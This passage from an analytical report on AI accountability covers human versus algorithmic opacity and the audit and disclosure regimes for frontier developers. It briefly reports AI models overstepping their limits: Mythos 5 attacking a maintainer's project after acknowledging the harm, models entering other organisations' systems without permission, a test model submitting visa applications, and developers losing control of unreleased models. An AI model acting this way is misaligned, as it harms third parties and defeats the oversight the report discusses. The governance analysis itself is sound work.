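Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), tried to explain why people worry less about human deciders. In each of three experiments, they asked about 400 Americans recruited online how well they understood a kind of decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the participants first had to explain in detail how the decision-maker reached it. The average ratings were:

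| Decision | Person, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending (judge) | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video job interview (recruiter) | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scan (radiologist) | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People felt that they understood a human's decisions much better than an algorithm's until they had to explain how the human made them. Bonezzi and colleagues think people had been imagining how they would decide themselves and assuming that a judge decides the same way. In another experiment, participants' ratings of how well they understood their own decision-making correlated more strongly with their ratings for a judge (0.76) than with those for an algorithm (0.48). When the researchers asked people to list how they differed from a radiologist, the illusion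 that they understood the radiologist shrank.

This is good evidence that the public's greater comfort with human deciders is partly an illusion. But the researchers measured how well laypeople thought they understood judges and algorithms, not how much an appeal court or an auditor could find out, so the result doesn't show that the two are equally opaque. Even after trying to explain, people still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm, which might reflect real knowledge of job interviews.

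Lazar thinks the comparison with private thoughts is irrelevant. An institution can say which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had the authority to decide, without analysing anybody's mind. American courts have taken much the same approach since *Morgan*. If explanation means this, the experiments on stockings and faces do little to support the first premise. But they don't count against machines either, since a bank could provide the same information about its software.

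### Whether equal transparency is enough

Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second. People's hidden processes are much alike, change slowly and have a long record, so others know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems differ widely in their data and goals, and developers replace them quickly. A model may be prejudiced in ways unfamiliar from human loan officers, and that prejudice may be hidden in new ways too. In the extreme case that worries writers such as Nick Bostrom, an AI might carry out its instructions in a way no human would consider. A plausible explanation afterwards would not be reassuring and might disguise the danger.

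This is a reason for inspection, since better-worded answers would not reveal an unfamiliar fault. The objection is much stronger for large neural networks than for a bank's model with three weights, which can fail in few unexpected ways and, once the weights are fixed, is more consistent than any loan officer.

Taylor mentions that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also want a higher standard for machines than for people. This is easiest to defend when a technical detail has made a machine go wrong. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, investigators needed to know that the flight software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. An account of what the software was meant to achieve would have been of little use. Similarly, nobody could repair the hospital program that used cost as a measure of need until someone knew what it was predicting. There is less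 to gain from examining how a person makes decisions, because nobody can open the mechanism and replace the faulty part.

Wide use of the same software is another reason to inspect it. As Lazar points out, the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. No single judge has that power. Shared software can also remove second chances. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse one in ten good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, one good applicant in 1,000 will be refused by all three, but if they all use the same model, one in ten will be.

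Examining a decision-maker costs less per decision when it makes more decisions. A $50,000 examination, roughly what it took to test Idaho's formula, would cost 50 cents per decision for a model that makes 100,000 decisions, and $250 per decision for a loan officer who makes 200 a year.

Machines are also easier to test, which supports the first premise but undermines the second. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to American employers. CVs with names common among white people got a response 9.65 per cent of the time, compared with 6.45 per cent for otherwise similar CVs with names common among black people. The study revealed discrimination across the job market but could not show how any one employer would have responded to the same CV under the other name. An auditor can submit the same application to a model twice, changing only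 the name. If a check is this easy and exact, it seems reasonable to require it of machines, even though nobody can require it of people. Most of this testing needs only queries, so it supports giving auditors access to the system but not necessarily to its weights.

Other objections to the double standard argument are defenses of answerability. Peters argues that when people give reasons, they often commit themselves to acting on them. A loan officer who says that she refused someone because of high debts will feel some pressure to refuse the next applicant with similar debts, and colleagues can hold her to it. Her reason may therefore become a good guide to her later decisions even if it explained the first one poorly. When a separate program generates explanations for a model, those explanations don't affect the model's later decisions.

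Research on choice blindness offers some support. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that people who had defended political answers they never gave moved towards those answers, and that the shift could still be measured a week later. These experiments cast doubt on people's knowledge of their past reasons, but they also suggest that the reasons people state influence what they think next. This influence can also do harm, since a person can become committed to a bad reason. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason, and accepts that machines may still be more accurate or trustworthy overall.

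Someone who is not satisfied with a person's first answer can also question them further, and the person can change the decision during the conversation. Pamuk counts the loss of such contact among the reasons automated advice is more troubling than the same advice from an official. A language model can answer further questions, but Mythos 5 wrote that an attack would harm real people and then carried it out. Unlike an official, a language model also can't lose a job for giving false answers.

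A bank can make some of the commitments that its model cannot. It can announce that it refuses people because of their debts, test whether the model follows that rule, and reverse the refusals that break it. Applicants could then hold the bank to its word. An employee who only reads a reason from a screen, and has no power to change the model or the decision, does not commit the bank or anyone else to that reason.

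## How AI developers answer for their systems

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, can harm people who never applied to them for anything. The software maintainer whose project Mythos 5 attacked, for example, had no refusal letter to dispute. Because there is often no single decision to appeal, these companies usually answer to a government or the public at large, which needs to know what a model can do, what could go wrong and how the company guards against it.

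### Documents that developers write about themselves

Developers publish four main kinds of document:

- Safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them.
- System cards report the results of those tests when a model comes out.
- Statements of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describe how a company wants its models to act.
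- Incident reports cover occasions when a model did something dangerous or got out of its test environment.

Frameworks and statements of intended behaviour are useful mainly because companies write them in advance. If a model then does something alarming, outsiders can tell whether the company broke its own rules and whether the model behaved as the company intended.

Developers first published these documents voluntarily. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. They can leave trade secrets and security details out of what they publish, but generally have to describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

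Judged by Bovens's elements of accountability, California's law is strong on information but weak on questioning. A company that materially changes its framework must publish a justification. The state's Attorney General can sue over a misleading statement, a missing report or a failure to follow the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law creates no procedure for officials to question a company about what it has published, and members of the public cannot sue for the penalties. The company also writes much of the standard by which a court would judge it, so a developer with a vague framework has few specific commitments it could violate.

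The European Union's arrangement is more complete on paper. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show that they do so by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their framework for managing these risks and a report on each such model, while the public may get only a summary. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, ask for access to source code and order a model off the market. The Act binds Meta and xAI even though Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

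Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and neither penalty can be imposed unless someone finds the violation.

### Scoring what they disclose

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score AI companies' disclosure on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. For the December 2025 edition, Alexander Wan and colleagues assessed 13 companies. Some companies compiled their own information, and the researchers searched for information on the others. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored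 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources and the effects of their models after release.

Part of that fall may be due to the researchers changing the indicators and adding companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. The index also records whether a company disclosed something, not whether anyone checked the disclosure or asked a follow-up question.

Incident reports are especially hard to judge from outside. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic reported that its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, as well as testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. Readers cannot rank the companies by these counts, because a developer that keeps few logs will have little to report. In October 2026, a White House task force told developers to report incidents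 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It did so after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

In a letter to Senate leaders that September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They wanted mandatory, independent audits because voluntary disclosure reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Published reports can neither confirm nor refute their complaint.

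### Letting auditors in

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the fullest case that publishing information is not enough. They think many details about safety and security should stay confidential, and that most readers could not interpret them anyway. They therefore want auditors to see model internals, training processes and records of management decisions, interview staff, and publish conclusions that others can rely on. They also want audits to cover the whole company. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing, so an auditor who looked only at released products could have missed them.

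Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second level requires more access to private information and covers more of the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet, so even a good audit today could miss a determined attempt to mislead.

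American companies have promised a form of auditing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). As Mascellino describes it, each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

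The Accord had no timetable until 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the dates that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic then accepted:

- By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

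Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It answers mainly to a committee of its own board, and the Accord creates no legal penalty. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

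In 2023, leading AI developers made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, some of which called for outside oversight. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half overall and 17 per cent for protecting model weights. Some companies may sensibly have kept precautions private, particularly on security, so actual compliance was probably better than the scores, and an external auditor could find out by how much.

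### Audit laws and bills

Illinois has gone further than the Accord by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act follows the same model as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audit duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

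The law firm Cooley (2026) fairly describes this as a move from disclosure to verification. But the auditor will verify compliance with the Act, under which the developer still writes its own framework, so a developer could pass with a model that is dangerous in a way its framework does not cover. Yearly audits may also be too infrequent. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want continuous monitoring and a new review after each major release or serious incident.

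Congress has passed nothing comparable. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Three newer or revised proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

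| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | House discussion draft, with one Republican backer | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Revised by Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, without her earlier Republican partner |
| Who examines models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
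| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before each release | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

Bills lapse when a Congress ends, which this one does in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

The SAFE AI draft combines the most inspection with the most serious consequences. Its resident evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so if an attack like the one by Mythos 5 did real damage, the victim might have a claim. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider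 the draft's biggest problem.

The proposals disagree about whether the government should do the testing itself. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends licensing private verifiers, as the original version of FRONTIER would have done. It argues that the science of testing has to develop quickly because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to count a model as safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal from OpenAI, argues instead that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five leading developers.

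The same comments identify a weakness in OpenAI's plan. The government's evaluators could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. An understaffed agency would then do little more than delay a release. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

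Federal officials can already examine some models before release. An executive order in June directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a scheme under which developers give the government access for up to 30 days beforehand. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) criticises the scheme as secretive. The public can't tell what officials looked for or whether they acted on what they found, though secrecy may be sensible for a model that can find security flaws.

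### Secrets, rituals and capture

Developers have reasons to resist close inspection. An auditor may learn how a company trains its models and then work for a rival, and each additional person with access to the weights is someone else a thief could target. Brundage and colleagues would let some auditors read the most sensitive material only on company premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. Cost is a weaker objection for the largest firms. A $5 million audit would cost a company at the Illinois threshold 1 per cent of its revenue, but would cost a company with revenue of $10 billion only 0.05 per cent.

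Other critics worry that audits will become a ritual. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The law let employers judge whether it covered them, so the researchers could not tell which of the others were breaking it. A law that covers a handful of AI developers based on their revenue leaves less room for that judgment, though Brundage and colleagues also fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

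Inspectors can also become too close to the people they inspect. American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its staff had deferred too much to the banks. The same could happen under the SAFE AI draft, whose evaluators would work alongside the developers every day. Reassigning evaluators regularly, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its inspectors at power plants, is one precaution.

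Private auditors have a more obvious conflict of interest, because the company they examine usually chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment testing the effect of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under this system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

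Both Illinois and the Accord leave the developer to hire its own auditor, much as the factories did before the experiment. Brundage and colleagues recommend looking urgently at other ways to pay auditors, and setting up a body to audit the auditors. Random assignment would be easy to copy, but rechecking auditors' work would be harder. An inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again and compare the result with a legal limit, whereas two competent, honest auditors might test the same model differently and reach different conclusions.
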